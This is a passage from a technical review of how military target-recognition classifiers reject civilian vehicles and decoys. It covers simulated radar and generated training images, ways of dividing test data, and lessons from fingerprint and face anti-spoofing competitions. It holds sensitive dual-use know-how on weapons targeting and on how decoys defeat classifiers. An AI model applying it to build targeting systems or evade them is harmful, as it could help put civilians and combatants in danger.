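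The three competing methods were reciprocal points with generated images, class anchor clustering (which trains the classifier so that each type forms a tight cluster around a fixed centre), and the well-trained plain classifier of Vaze and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Known types | Unknown types | SCOUR | Reciprocal points | Anchor clustering | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
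| Seven military types | Pickup, sport utility vehicle, T-72, ZSU-23-4 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Tracked | Wheeled, including both civilian types | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Wheeled, including both civilian types | Tracked | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

SCOUR did best each time, but the comparison may have been unfair to the other methods. With tracked vehicles as the known types, the reciprocal-points network identified only 27.8% of them correctly, while guessing among the five types would get about 20%. That network had barely learned its targets, so its results are a poor test of its rejection method. The last two splits also treat one of the MT-LB and the D-20 as known and the other as unknown, although the two always appear together, so some chips may show parts of both.

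Replacing SCOUR's small network with a larger one raised its naming accuracy on the first split from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. This runs against the positive correlation that Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and rejection, though it is only one pair of networks.

The second split comes closest to testing whether SCOUR rejects civilian traffic, but its score of 0.79 covers six unknown types together, four of them military. SCOUR might reject pickups easily and struggle with the BTR-70, or the reverse. In the third split, the pickup and the sport utility vehicle are among the types SCOUR has to recognise.

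### Training with civilian vehicles as non-targets

Neither study trained on civilian vehicles as labelled non-targets. Maksimovic and colleagues came closer by training networks to separate civilian trucks from military vehicles. They took the civilian images from CIFAR-10 and added 1,860 military images from open sources, reduced to the same tiny format. Their main network reached at most 99% accuracy on its training images, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on new vehicles. Because the two classes came from different collections, the network could also have used differences in how the images were selected and processed.

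*Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026), a follow-up, reports that one network tended to classify civilian trucks as military if they had dark cabs or pulled long green loads. Both it and a conventional network misclassified a fire engine. The networks may have learned to associate red with military vehicles because some of the military training images show guns firing with a red flame. According to the follow-up, the dataset is too small for firm conclusions.

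Rodger, Connor and Robertson (2016), in *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs*, trained a thermal classifier with an explicit "false alarm" class of cloud edges, bushes, branches and corners of buildings. The classifier rejected 238 of 246 false alarms and wrongly rejected 4 of 81 drones. When they added a class for very distant targets and retrained, it rejected 185 of 201 false alarms and wrongly rejected 10 of 65 drones. These results show that a reject class can handle familiar clutter, but not whether it can reject civilian vehicles, because a civilian lorry would have counted as a correct "land vehicle".

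None of these studies trained the same network with and without civilian negatives, so they cannot show how much such examples help. A small version of that experiment could use DSIAC's images, training one network on the military types alone and another with the pickup added as a non-target, then testing both on the sport utility vehicle. Even a good result would be weak evidence that the network can reject decoys, because it can reject pickups by learning that tanks have tracks, a turret and a long gun, all of which an inflatable tank imitates.

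### How many reports are real

Even a low false-acceptance rate can produce mostly false reports when civilian vehicles greatly outnumber targets. If a share π of the objects are targets, and the classifier accepts a share d of targets and f of non-targets, the share of its reports that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, the classifier reported 9 of the 10 targets and about 50 of the 990 non-targets, so only 15% of its reports were targets. Cutting false acceptance from 5% to 1% would leave about 10 false reports and raise that share to 48%. The table shows how the share changes for different proportions of targets, with detection kept at 90%.

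| Targets among the objects | 5% false acceptance | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 47% |

The same classifier could therefore be useful against an armoured column and nearly useless on a busy civilian road.

An overall false-acceptance rate also doesn't show which non-targets the classifier accepts. If 100 of the 990 non-targets are civilian vehicles and the rest are clutter (bushes and rocks), a classifier that rejects all the clutter but accepts half the civilian vehicles still has a false-acceptance rate of about 5%. More training on clutter would not help it, but reducing its errors on civilian vehicles from 50% to 10% would raise the share of its reports that are real targets from 15% to 47%.

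Reaching 90% detection with 1% false acceptance takes an AUROC of about 0.995 if the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width. None of the DSIAC results above is that high. Under the same assumption, SCOUR, with an AUROC of 0.90, would detect only about 30% of targets at 1% false acceptance. Among the 1,000 objects, it would find 3 targets, miss 7 and make 10 false reports.

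### When the lorry is a target

Armed forces use pickups and lorries too, and a classifier that learns to reject these types will also reject the military ones. Existing datasets differ in how they label them. *FDCT* uses a second infrared collection in which the pickup is a target class alongside the Humvee and the M35, an American army lorry. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) includes military trucks among the vehicles to recognise in three videos from Ukraine. Its general-purpose model, which had no special training on these vehicles, correctly classified 81% of the images in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. Not all of its errors involved trucks, but the range shows how unreliable a label can be in poor footage.

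Suppose 200 similar pickups pass a camera and 10 are carrying ammunition under a cover. If nothing visible distinguishes the 10, hard-negative training cannot teach a classifier to separate them from the rest, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier can only give each pickup a 5% probability of being a target. Any threshold above 5% rejects all 200, including the 10 targets, and any lower threshold accepts all 200, including the 190 civilian pickups.

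Some military pickups look different from civilian ones, for instance those with a gun mounted on the back. Developers can include these as targets and unarmed pickups as hard negatives, so that the network can learn to distinguish them by the gun. But at 3,000 metres the gun may be less than a pixel wide, and the network may then reject the armed pickup along with the unarmed ones.

Another option is to keep "pickup" and "lorry" as named classes, separate from the targets and the reject class. The software then reports the type of vehicle, and an analyst judges how the vehicle is being used from other evidence, such as its route or the vehicles around it. This avoids discarding military lorries automatically, but it sends much of the civilian traffic back to analysts, whose workload the software was meant to reduce.

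## Simulated and generated confusers and decoys

Developers can photograph as many civilian pickups as they like, but decoys are harder to collect because their owners have no reason to let an opponent study them from every side. Radar images are scarce even for ordinary vehicles. Imaging a single vehicle at every degree of azimuth and three depression angles takes 1,080 images, and repeating that for four turret positions on three kinds of ground takes 12,960. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay et al., 2025) concludes that nobody can measure all these combinations for both the targets and the objects that resemble them, which leaves simulation as the only workable source.

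Besides simulating radar images, developers can replace real images by rendering ordinary pictures from 3D models, editing photographs with a generative model, or using a network to generate objects that belong to no known class. Sisti and Bennette, who compared ways of obtaining such examples, point out that ready-made features suited to rejection are hard to find, so a network often has to learn them, and it can be trained on out-of-distribution examples to do so. If those examples are artificial, what the network learns depends partly on how developers made them.

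### From a 3D model to a radar image

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, describe a simulator called Salsa. It produces a radar image as follows:

1. Load a 3D model of the vehicle, made of small flat facets. The team used one off-the-shelf model from the internet for each of the ten MSTAR types.
2. Give each facet a material, which determines how strongly it reflects radio waves.
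3. Place the model on a patch of rough ground.
4. Send a dense bundle of rays from the radar's position. Each ray bounces from facet to facet as light does between mirrors, and at the last facet the software calculates the radio field that returns to the radar. Engineers call this method shooting and bouncing rays.
5. Add up the returns on a grid. The result is an ideal image with perfectly sharp points and no noise.
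6. Blur the points and add noise to match the real radar.

Repeating this for three depression angles and every half degree of the circle gave 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. To save time, Salsa calculates each image from a single antenna position, so it leaves out effects that build up as a real aircraft flies past. During training, the software randomly varies the resolution, background, noise and the vehicle's position in the chip. To simulate a decoy, developers would change the model and the materials, and they would have to know or guess both.

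A classifier trained only on Salsa's images correctly named about 86% of real MSTAR images, but its accuracy depended on details of the simulation. It fell to 77.9% when Camus and colleagues left out the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. It was 79.4% with perfectly flat ground and 82.3% to 86.4% with nine kinds of rough ground.

The choice of simulator also affects accuracy. In the 2025 study, Camus and colleagues compared Salsa with MOCEM, an older program that searches the 3D model for standard reflecting shapes such as plates and corners. With the same models, materials and training method, accuracy was 86.4% for Salsa and 80.6% for MOCEM. Training on both sets of images raised it to 87.9%, though the classifier still labelled 20.4% of the T-72 images as T-62s. None of these tests included confusers, but they show that a simulated signature depends on the simulator's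 assumptions. A network could therefore learn to separate simulated tanks from simulated decoys by a detail that is absent from both real tanks and real decoys.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's SAMPLE set contains 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images of ten vehicle types, according to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024). The paired images match more closely than developers could expect with an opponent's equipment. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* explains that the simulations used 3D models of the actual vehicles that the radar had measured. The dataset's makers also shifted the measured images to line up with the simulated ones, which requires already knowing which vehicle is in the image. Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers on SAMPLE's simulated images and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured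 ones. Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions.

Even in SAMPLE, the simulated ground is a uniform rough surface with visibly different speckle and reflectivity from the measured ground, as *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes. A network trained on measured tanks and simulated decoys could separate them by the ground alone.

Developers have tried to make simulated images more realistic by passing them through another network trained on measured images. But Camus and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which such a network could not refine images of vehicle types that were absent from its training data, as a new decoy would be.

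### Ten targets and three trained confusers

Flynn and colleagues tested whether computing power could make up for a shortage of measured images. They took their ten targets and all their confusers from SAMPLE+, an extension of SAMPLE with more MSTAR vehicles. They used three of the confusers in training and held out the rest. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a standard 18-layer design, with the Objectosphere loss.

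The training set consisted of simulated images of the thirteen target and trained-confuser types, plus between 0 and 250 measured images of the same types, or at most about 19 per type. All the remaining measured images went into the test set. For each amount of measured data, the experimenters trained 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then combined them either by averaging their outputs or with a small extra network that learned to weight them.

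| Networks | Measured images in training | AUROC | Targets named correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.823 | 43% | 41% |
| One | 250 | 0.912 | 86% | 71% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 0.797 | 35% | 32% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 0.952 | 92% | 74% |
| 25, learned weighting | 0 | 0.813 | 33% | 39% |
| 25, learned weighting | 250 | 0.951 | 92% | 76% |

The measured images made the largest difference, doubling the share of targets that a single network named correctly. Averaging helped only when training included some measured images. According to the paper's text, averaging improved the AUROC at every level of measured data, but the paper's summary gives 0.823 for one network and 0.797 for 25 when all the training images were simulated. Averaging removes errors that differ from network to network, but these 25 had all learned from the same simulated images and so probably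 shared any errors those images caused.

Training on simulated images alone can give better results than 43%, since Camus and his co-workers reached 88% that way. Their vehicles and simulators were different, but they also varied the training images far more. The 43% may therefore reflect the training method as much as the simulator.

The network separated targets from unfamiliar vehicles with an AUROC of 0.82, which is odd given that it correctly identified fewer than half the targets. Some of the separation may have come from how the images were processed. The paper refers to its vehicles by number, but SAMPLE has exactly ten types, so the ten targets may have been SAMPLE's original types and the confusers may have come from the MSTAR additions. If so, the two groups of images may have differed in details such as centring.

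The overall accuracy counts both correctly classified targets and rejected confusers as successes. It was well below the accuracy on targets alone, even with an AUROC of 0.95, because the classifier labeled many held-out confusers as target types 6 and 9.

Flynn and colleagues also appear to have chosen the threshold on the test data. They took it from the ROC curve and mention no separate set of images for choosing it. They reserved some training images for validation, but those could not have included held-out confusers. If this was the curve used to calculate the reported AUROC, they fitted the threshold to confusers that were supposed to be unfamiliar. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance and would probably get an overall accuracy somewhat below 74%. The AUROC and the accuracy on targets alone would stay the same.

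The experiment does not show how much the trained confusers contributed, because every network was trained on the same three. The measured images covered both targets and trained confusers, so the improvement could have come from either.

### Outliers that a network invents

Some methods generate non-targets without a 3D model. Many use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

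In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN to produce an image of any requested class, then requested mixtures of classes. If the classes were vehicles, a request for 60% tank and 40% lorry would ideally produce something in between. They kept the images that an ordinary classifier failed to assign to the main class in the mixture, and trained a new network with these images as an extra "unknown" class before applying OpenMax. This improved on plain OpenMax for handwritten digits and for a larger set of symbols, although poor generated images limited the results on the symbols.

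The method assumes that unknown classes share properties with the known ones. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar lorry, but a decoy tank copies the shape of one target in a different material, such as fabric, which no blend of steel vehicles can produce. Counterfactual images may come closer to decoys. *Deep Learning and Open Set Malware Classification* (2020) describes a network that encodes a real image and decodes a similar one that belongs to none of the known classes. Like a decoy, the result resembles a target without being one, but it may not be something anyone could build. The confusing images used in reciprocal-points training have the same limitation.

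In *Threshold-Free Adaptive Open-Set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition*, Li, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on seven MSTAR types plus an eighth class of radar chips generated by a GAN. They penalized the generator for producing near-identical pairs. With the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 held out, accuracy over known and unknown images was 91.7%, compared with 85.8% for reciprocal points and 69.6% for OpenMax. Xiao and colleagues had reached 89.0% on the same split without generated unknowns. Li and colleagues report no results without the generated chips, and they also softened the training labels, one of the changes Vaze and colleagues used to improve a plain classifier. The generated chips may therefore account for only part of the gain.

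Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, produce much more convincing pictures. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They trained a classifier whose features for a photograph of a hen align with Stable Diffusion's numerical code for the word "hen". They then took the features of a hen near the edge of its class, moved them further out at random, and passed the result to Stable Diffusion in place of the word, which produced a realistic picture of something not quite a hen.

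Training against outlier pictures generated by Stable Diffusion gave an average AUROC of 92.0% on a hundred ImageNet classes. The best method without outliers reached 91.6%, and a plain softmax threshold reached 90.0%. Outliers from a GAN did far worse than no outliers, with an AUROC of 67.0%, and cut accuracy on the known classes from 87.6% to 79.5%. Two methods that generate outliers as feature vectors instead of pictures reached 90.0% and 89.0%. Even the best generated outliers brought only a small improvement, although Stable Diffusion had learned from five billion captioned images. Radar has no comparable source of training data, so a radar version would need a different generator and might produce much poorer outliers.

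### Rendered aircraft

*Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models* (Bapst, Tran and colleagues, 2017) addresses the opposite shortage, a lack of photographs of the target. The team, mainly at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, rendered a single overhead view of a C-130 transport aircraft on a black background and made 2,000 variants by shifting, rotating, rescaling and degrading it. They tested on real aerial photographs of the C-130 and of other aircraft, including the P-3, which also has four propeller engines.

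The most successful version of the classifier ranked real C-130s as more C-130-like than the other aircraft. But the real C-130s scored so differently from the rendered ones that a threshold set on the rendered images would probably have rejected most of the real ones. Bapst and colleagues concluded that developers still need some real images of the target to set the threshold. Another version, trained only on a rendered P-3, could not separate real P-3s from real C-130s.

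The most relevant result for decoys came from a classifier trained on rendered targets and photographs of other aircraft. It gave real images of the target negative scores, meaning non-target, and these overlapped heavily with the scores of other aircraft. All the training targets were renderings and all the non-targets were photographs, so the classifier could treat the qualities of a photograph as evidence against a target. Training on photographed tanks and rendered decoys could cause the reverse error, and the classifier might accept a photograph of a real decoy because all the tanks in training were photographed.

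### Adding camouflage to photographs

Generative editing starts with a photograph and changes only part of it, which should leave fewer artificial features than rendering the whole scene. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used it to prepare a detector for camouflaged vehicles. The work, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University, did not involve decoys. The basic procedure was:

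1. Collect 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types.
2. Write a prompt that asks for foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage while keeping the vehicle and the scene unchanged.
3. Run each photograph through an image-editing model, either Qwen Image Edit or Flux.2 Dev, to make 1,080 edited images in all.
4. Keep the vehicle's name from the original photograph and have a ready-made detector draw a box around the vehicle. People then correct any boxes that are missing or wrong.
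5. Mix the edited images with the originals and train the detector.

The team then tested the detector on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. As a control, they replaced the edited images with originals in which black bars hid parts of the vehicle without imitating camouflage. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector finds and classifies vehicles.

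| Training images | Uncamouflaged test | Camouflaged test |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| 75% originals, 25% Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 |
| 75% originals, 25% Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 |
| 75% originals, 25% black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen only | 72.4 | 54.9 |
| Flux only | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Black bars only | 77.0 | 54.7 |

Adding a moderate share of Qwen's images to the training data recovered almost half of the performance the detector had lost to camouflage. Training on vehicles partly covered by black bars produced nearly half of that improvement, so some of the benefit came simply from training on partly hidden vehicles.

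When trained only on Flux's images, the detector performed poorly even on uncamouflaged vehicles, where its score fell to 28.4. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the detector having learned to rely on editing artefacts that real photographs lack. The absence of original images from training explains only a small part of the fall, because a detector trained only on images with black bars had also never seen a completely uncovered vehicle, yet it scored 77.0. Flux also followed the prompts less faithfully than Qwen, which may have contributed.

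Repairing the images did not reliably help. Flux tended to render the camouflage more sharply than the rest of the photograph, but blurring made little difference. A second pass through a diffusion model lowered the score on camouflaged vehicles when a quarter of the images were edited. Removing the roughly 10% of images with obvious faults, such as a missing gun barrel, had no consistent effect.

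The editing models also did poorly on multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military material that was probably rare in their training data. Qwen's edited images lowered the score on it from 75.4 to 70.9. After the team fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited images made up half the training set. Photographs of inflatable tanks may be similarly rare in general image collections. If so, a generator would need real examples of decoys before it could produce useful images of them.

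### How much a generator can vary

Generating thousands of decoy images won't necessarily cover designs the developers have never seen. Combining five shapes, four coatings, six kinds of ground and 720 viewing directions gives 86,400 images, but only 20 different decoys. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of outliers mattered more than their number, and these decoys differ only in what the developers thought to change.

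Varying a factor in the training data helps a classifier handle changes in that factor. On simulated test images, Camus and colleagues found that classifiers trained with one kind of ground lost 3.7 percentage points on average when the ground changed. Training with all nine kinds removed this loss. But somebody first had to realise that ground roughness mattered, and the team had not yet varied turret positions or fuel tanks. Similarly, varying the coating of a simulated decoy prepares a classifier for other coatings. The classifier may still be unprepared for a decoy that differs in a feature the developers kept fixed, unless it has learned a property that all real tanks share and the simulator reproduces that property correctly.

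Generated decoys can also mislead a network. If every tank in training is a photograph and every decoy comes from one generator, the network may just learn the generator's texture, much as the networks of Hendrycks and colleagues memorised artificial noise. It will also reject new decoys from the same generator, so testing on held-out types of generated decoy will not reveal the problem. A real inflatable tank lacks that texture, and the network may accept it. Stein and colleagues edited images of every vehicle type, so the artefacts had no direct link to any label, but training only on Flux's images still failed. If the decoys were generated and the tanks photographed, the artefacts would coincide exactly with the label.

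Developers can reduce this risk by producing targets and decoys in the same way. Flynn and colleagues trained on simulated versions of both targets and confusers, so the classifier could not use the simulator's style to identify a confuser. Differences between targets and decoys that exist only in the simulator would remain, such as an unrealistic echo from a coating. Training on decoys from one simulator and testing on decoys from another would expose some of these errors, though not those that both simulators share.

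Testing ultimately requires real decoys. Camus and colleagues suggest that measured images are more useful for adjusting a simulation and checking the classifier than for training it. Flynn and colleagues, however, found that about 19 measured images per type greatly improved training. A team that has captured only one kind of decoy cannot fully follow both approaches, because training on that decoy leaves no unfamiliar real one for the test.

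## What a test on unseen types measures

Even a team with many captured decoys can learn little from them if it divides them badly between training and testing. A test decoy may be one already used in training, a new copy of a familiar design, or something quite unlike the training set. A high score means something different in each case, and only a high score on unfamiliar decoys is much evidence of how the classifier will handle what an opponent builds next.

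### Five ways to divide the same images

Suppose the team has decoys of six designs from three workshops, with five copies of each design and 200 images of each copy, or 6,000 images in all. The usual procedure is to set aside a random fifth of the images for the test. Each copy then contributes about 160 images to training and 40 to the test, so every copy in the test has almost certainly appeared in training. A network could get a perfect score by memorising details of each copy's images, such as a patch on one inflatable decoy or the bushes behind another.

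| Divided by | What the test images show | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The same copies as in training, sometimes seconds apart | The network recognises decoys it has already seen |
| Individual object | New copies of familiar designs | It will recognise more copies from the same production line |
| Type | Designs missing from training | It can reject some new designs from familiar workshops |
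| Maker or material | A workshop or a fabric missing from training | Rejection does not depend on one workshop's habits or one fabric |
| Date | Whatever appeared after the training data ended | The training would have held up over that period |

The real targets also need to be divided between the training and test sets. If the same T-72 appears in both, the test will understate how many real tanks the classifier wrongly rejects. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* gives an idea of how large the error can be. It reports on networks trained on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with added noise, using a threshold set to reject 1% of such images. On new images generated in the same way, four networks rejected 1.3% to 1.6%. On measured images of the same vehicles, they rejected 16% to 32% over the same range of angles and 82% to 96% at a steeper angle.

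The LivDet fingerprint competition provides evidence about dividing training and test data by individual. The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University have organised it since 2009, and entrants' software must distinguish live fingers from fakes made of materials such as gelatine or latex. In 2017 the organisers let some people's fingers appear in both training and test data. Fakes made of liquid Ecoflex were very easy to detect that year but of only average difficulty in 2019. In *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022) attribute this change to the shared fingers, to a novice having made some of the 2017 fakes, and to differences in the competing software.

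Dividing the data by individual can also give a misleading result by chance. In the 2013 LivDet fingerprint competition, the organisers' own benchmark software had an error rate of 41% on one random division of people. When the organisers redrew the division 1,000 times, the error rate averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points (Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues, 2016, *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series*). A team with four real tanks should expect similar instability and repeat the test with different tanks held back.

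### Why a thousand images of one decoy count once

Suppose developers hold back three decoy designs from training, take a thousand images of each, and find that the classifier rejects all 3,000. They want to know how it handles other designs, but they have sampled only three. The images of each design are not independent, because whatever gives away one image, such as a seam, probably gives away most of the other 999. The developers therefore can't conclude that the classifier's true acceptance rate is very probably below 0.1%, as they could if the images were independent samples of everything it will meet.

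To put a number on this, call a type "accepted" if the classifier accepts more than some fixed share of its images, say 10%. Let q be the share of all types that the classifier would accept. If the developers draw k types at random, the chance that the classifier rejects all of them is (1 − q)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For three types, the bound is 63%, because a classifier that accepts 63% of all designs still has a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting three chosen at random. The last column of the table gives the bound if the classifier accepts one of the tested types.

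| Types tested | Bound if the classifier rejects them all | Bound if it accepts one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Wang and colleagues' radar experiment used 1,838 test images of held-out vehicles, but they covered only seven types. Even if every type counted as rejected, the bound would still be 35%.

The calculation depends on what counts as a type. One inflatable in four coatings might be four types or one, and counting it as four may make the evidence look stronger than it is. It is also possible to count several types as one. In 2015 a company submitted a complete fingerprint scanner to LivDet, knowing that the test would include fakes made of Play-Doh. The scanner accepted 11% of fakes from the recipes announced beforehand but only 1% of fakes from two secret recipes, the reverse of what one would expect. Ghiani and colleagues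 traced the errors mainly to the colour of the Play-Doh. The scanner caught yellow and white fakes reliably but not some other colours, so for this scanner Play-Doh was several types.

The formula also assumes that decoys are drawn at random. This is hard to defend even without an opponent, because people collect the decoys they can get. With an opponent, the assumption fails completely, because the opponent can choose designs that work. Suppose a classifier would accept 10% of all feasible designs. An opponent who can try ten unrelated designs has a 65% chance of finding at least one that it accepts, and can then build only that one.

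### Fake fingerprints

Few published studies test a classifier on types of military decoy that it was not trained on. The best-measured parallel is the detection of fake fingerprints and faces, where developers also train detectors on some types of fake and then encounter others.

LivDet 2015 offers the cleanest comparison of familiar and new materials. For each of four scanners, the test included fakes made from the training materials and fakes made from two new ones. The table gives the share of fakes accepted when the software rejects 1% of live fingers. The averages cover three of the four best entries.

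| Scanner | Best entry, familiar materials | Best entry, new materials | Average, familiar | Average, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmatch | 1.9% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| Biometrika | 12.6% | 20.4% | 21.4% | 32.4% |
| Green Bit | 15.2% | 23.4% | 42.2% | 50.8% |
| Digital Persona | 16.0% | 25.3% | 48.7% | 53.8% |

New materials raised the best entry's false acceptances by roughly 50 to 90 percent. Its performance clearly worsened but did not collapse, so training on some fakes evidently helped it detect others. The choice of scanner mattered even more, since the best entry did better on new materials with the Crossmatch than on familiar ones with any other scanner. Ghiani and colleagues add that the size of the drop in performance is unpredictable because it depends on the material, and two new materials per scanner are very few.

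From 2017 onwards, the organisers tested mainly on materials missing from training. The three best entries in each edition accepted an average of 5.0% of fakes in 2017, 4.8% in 2019 and 27.0% in 2021. The series is a little like a split by date, and extrapolating from the first two values would have greatly underestimated the third.

The 2021 fakes differed from the training fakes in two ways. Some were made with a new technique that starts from photographs of prints left on smartphone screens, while all the training fakes came from moulds of willing volunteers' fingers. The 2021 fakes also included glue-like materials, while the training fakes were all latex or silicone. Even on moulded fakes alone, the three best entries accepted 17.1%, and the two materials that got through most often were both glue-like. Micheletto and colleagues conclude that the software had never learned to recognise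 glue. For decoys, this suggests that the range of materials in training matters as well as the number of designs, since a classifier trained on ten inflatable decoys may be prepared for another inflatable but not for a plywood decoy.

The 2023 competition changed the scanner as well. *LivDet2023* (2023) reports that entries accepted 14.9% of fakes on average with two scanners that the entrants knew, and 39.6% with two that they did not. For the unknown scanners, entrants also received images of live fingers but no fakes, and the organisers deliberately limited the fakes in the test to those made with the photographic technique. One therefore can't say how much each change contributed, though an army using a new sensor against a new decoy would also face several changes at once.

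In 2025 the organisers supplied no training data at all, and each team chose and declared its own. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025), in *LivDet2025*, give these results for the three entries that used ordinary contact scanners:

| Entry | Scanner | Live fingers rejected | Moulded fakes accepted | Fakes from photographed prints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV | Dermalog | 0.9% | 7.1% | 46.2% |
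| JIIOV | Green Bit | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |
| Dermalog | Dermalog | 1.8% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| Dermalog | Green Bit | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 13.3% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| UNIFESP | Green Bit | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |

An average over both kinds of fake would hide the most important result, that two of the entries are good against one technique and close to useless against the other. It is less clear which fakes were new to which entries. JIIOV and Dermalog both declared training data from LivDet 2021, whose test set contained fakes made from photographed prints, so they may have seen some. UNIFESP, a Brazilian university, declared only data from 2017 and earlier, before the competition used the technique, but its entry accepted the fewest of these fakes. On the Dermalog scanner, this is partly because the entry was strict, rejecting one live finger in eight. On the Green Bit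 scanner it rejected about one in 46, so strictness is not the full explanation.

A fourth entry, also from Dermalog, worked on smartphone photographs of fingers. On photographs from a Huawei phone, it accepted only 0.1% of fakes, its lowest rate for any phone, but it also rejected 93% of live fingers. On those from iPhones and a Samsung, it rejected at most 1.4% of live fingers and accepted 0.6% to 4.4% of fakes. Orrù and colleagues note that the training data included the devices on which it did well.

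### Fake faces

Face researchers usually hold out one kind of fake at a time. *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019) established this practice with a collection of 13 kinds, including printed photographs, masks and make-up. Developers train a detector on 12 kinds and 80% of the real-face videos, test it on the remaining kind and the other 20%, and repeat until each kind has been held out. The collectors ran an existing detector while filming and kept videos of fakes that it classified as real, so these fakes are probably harder to detect than a random sample.

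Results vary greatly between unseen types. *Physics-Guided Spoof Trace Disentanglement for Generic Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) reports that a detector caught none of the make-up meant to hide the wearer's identity when training included no examples of it. According to the paper, this is because such make-up looks very much like a real face and unlike any of the other fakes. A good decoy likewise looks very much like a real target and unlike other non-targets.

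Detectors have since improved greatly. *FMA-Net* (2026) compares nine methods on one collection of faces, holding out each of seven kinds of fake in turn. Its own method combines ordinary colour images with infrared and depth. The table shows four of the nine. Each value is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected.

| Method | Familiar kinds | Average over seven held-out kinds | Worst held-out kind |
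|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PixBiS | 1.8% | 10.5% | 49.7% (flexible masks) |
| CMFL | 1.7% | 7.7% | 33.5% (glasses) |
| CPL-CLIP | 0.8% | 2.2% | 13.3% (glasses) |
| FMA-Net | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.4% (glasses) |

The oldest and newest of these methods differ by about one percentage point on familiar kinds, so a test on those kinds would not reveal the larger gap between them on flexible masks. Averaging the two error rates also understates the worst cases. If MC-PixBiS rejected almost no real faces, its average of 49.7% means it accepted nearly every flexible mask. Under the same assumption, FMA-Net accepted about one in nine of the fakes with glasses.

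*Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) held out 14 kinds in turn, using only ordinary colour images. The average error, again over both types of mistake, was 3.4%. It was 0.2% on seven of the kinds, but 9.2% on videos replayed on a screen and 12.5% on make-up that hides identity. An older method in the same comparison had an error of 1.3% on that make-up, but 24.5% on make-up used to impersonate someone else, where the new method had 0.2%. The hardest kind therefore depends on the detector as well as the fake, so developers can't assume that the decoy that defeated the last classifier is the right one for testing the next.

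These experiments test 14 networks on one kind each, rather than one network on 14 kinds. A developer would train the deployed network on all 14, leaving no unseen kind to test it on. So the results are better evidence about the training method than about any particular network.

All 14 kinds also come from one collection, with much the same cameras and lighting. The radar tests with MSTAR have the same weakness. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, warn that a change of sensor or lighting can take a face detector from near-perfect to nearly random. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) uses a harder test that changes both the collection and the kind of fake. Developers train on real faces from one collection, then test on real faces and a single kind of fake from another.

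### How far the parallel goes

Fake fingers and inflatable tanks pose the same basic problem. Each is a physical copy, made in a cheaper material, that reproduces only some of the original's features, and a classifier has to tell it from the original using a sensor image. The fingerprint results therefore make it plausible that training on decoys made of several materials helps a classifier reject decoys made of other materials, and that a new way of making decoys can undo much of that benefit.

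I would not carry over the error rates themselves, though. (The wording of a rate such as "5% of fakes accepted" hides how favourable the conditions were.)

 

A finger rests on a glass plate a few millimetres from the sensor, always at the same scale and nearly the same angle, and a face is usually within a few metres of the camera. A tank may be three kilometres away, half hidden by a hedge, and only 25 pixels long in an infrared image. At that distance, the (kinds of) details that reveal a fake finger, such as the texture of the material, are the first to disappear. Judging by this difference alone, error rates should be higher for military targets than for fingers and faces.

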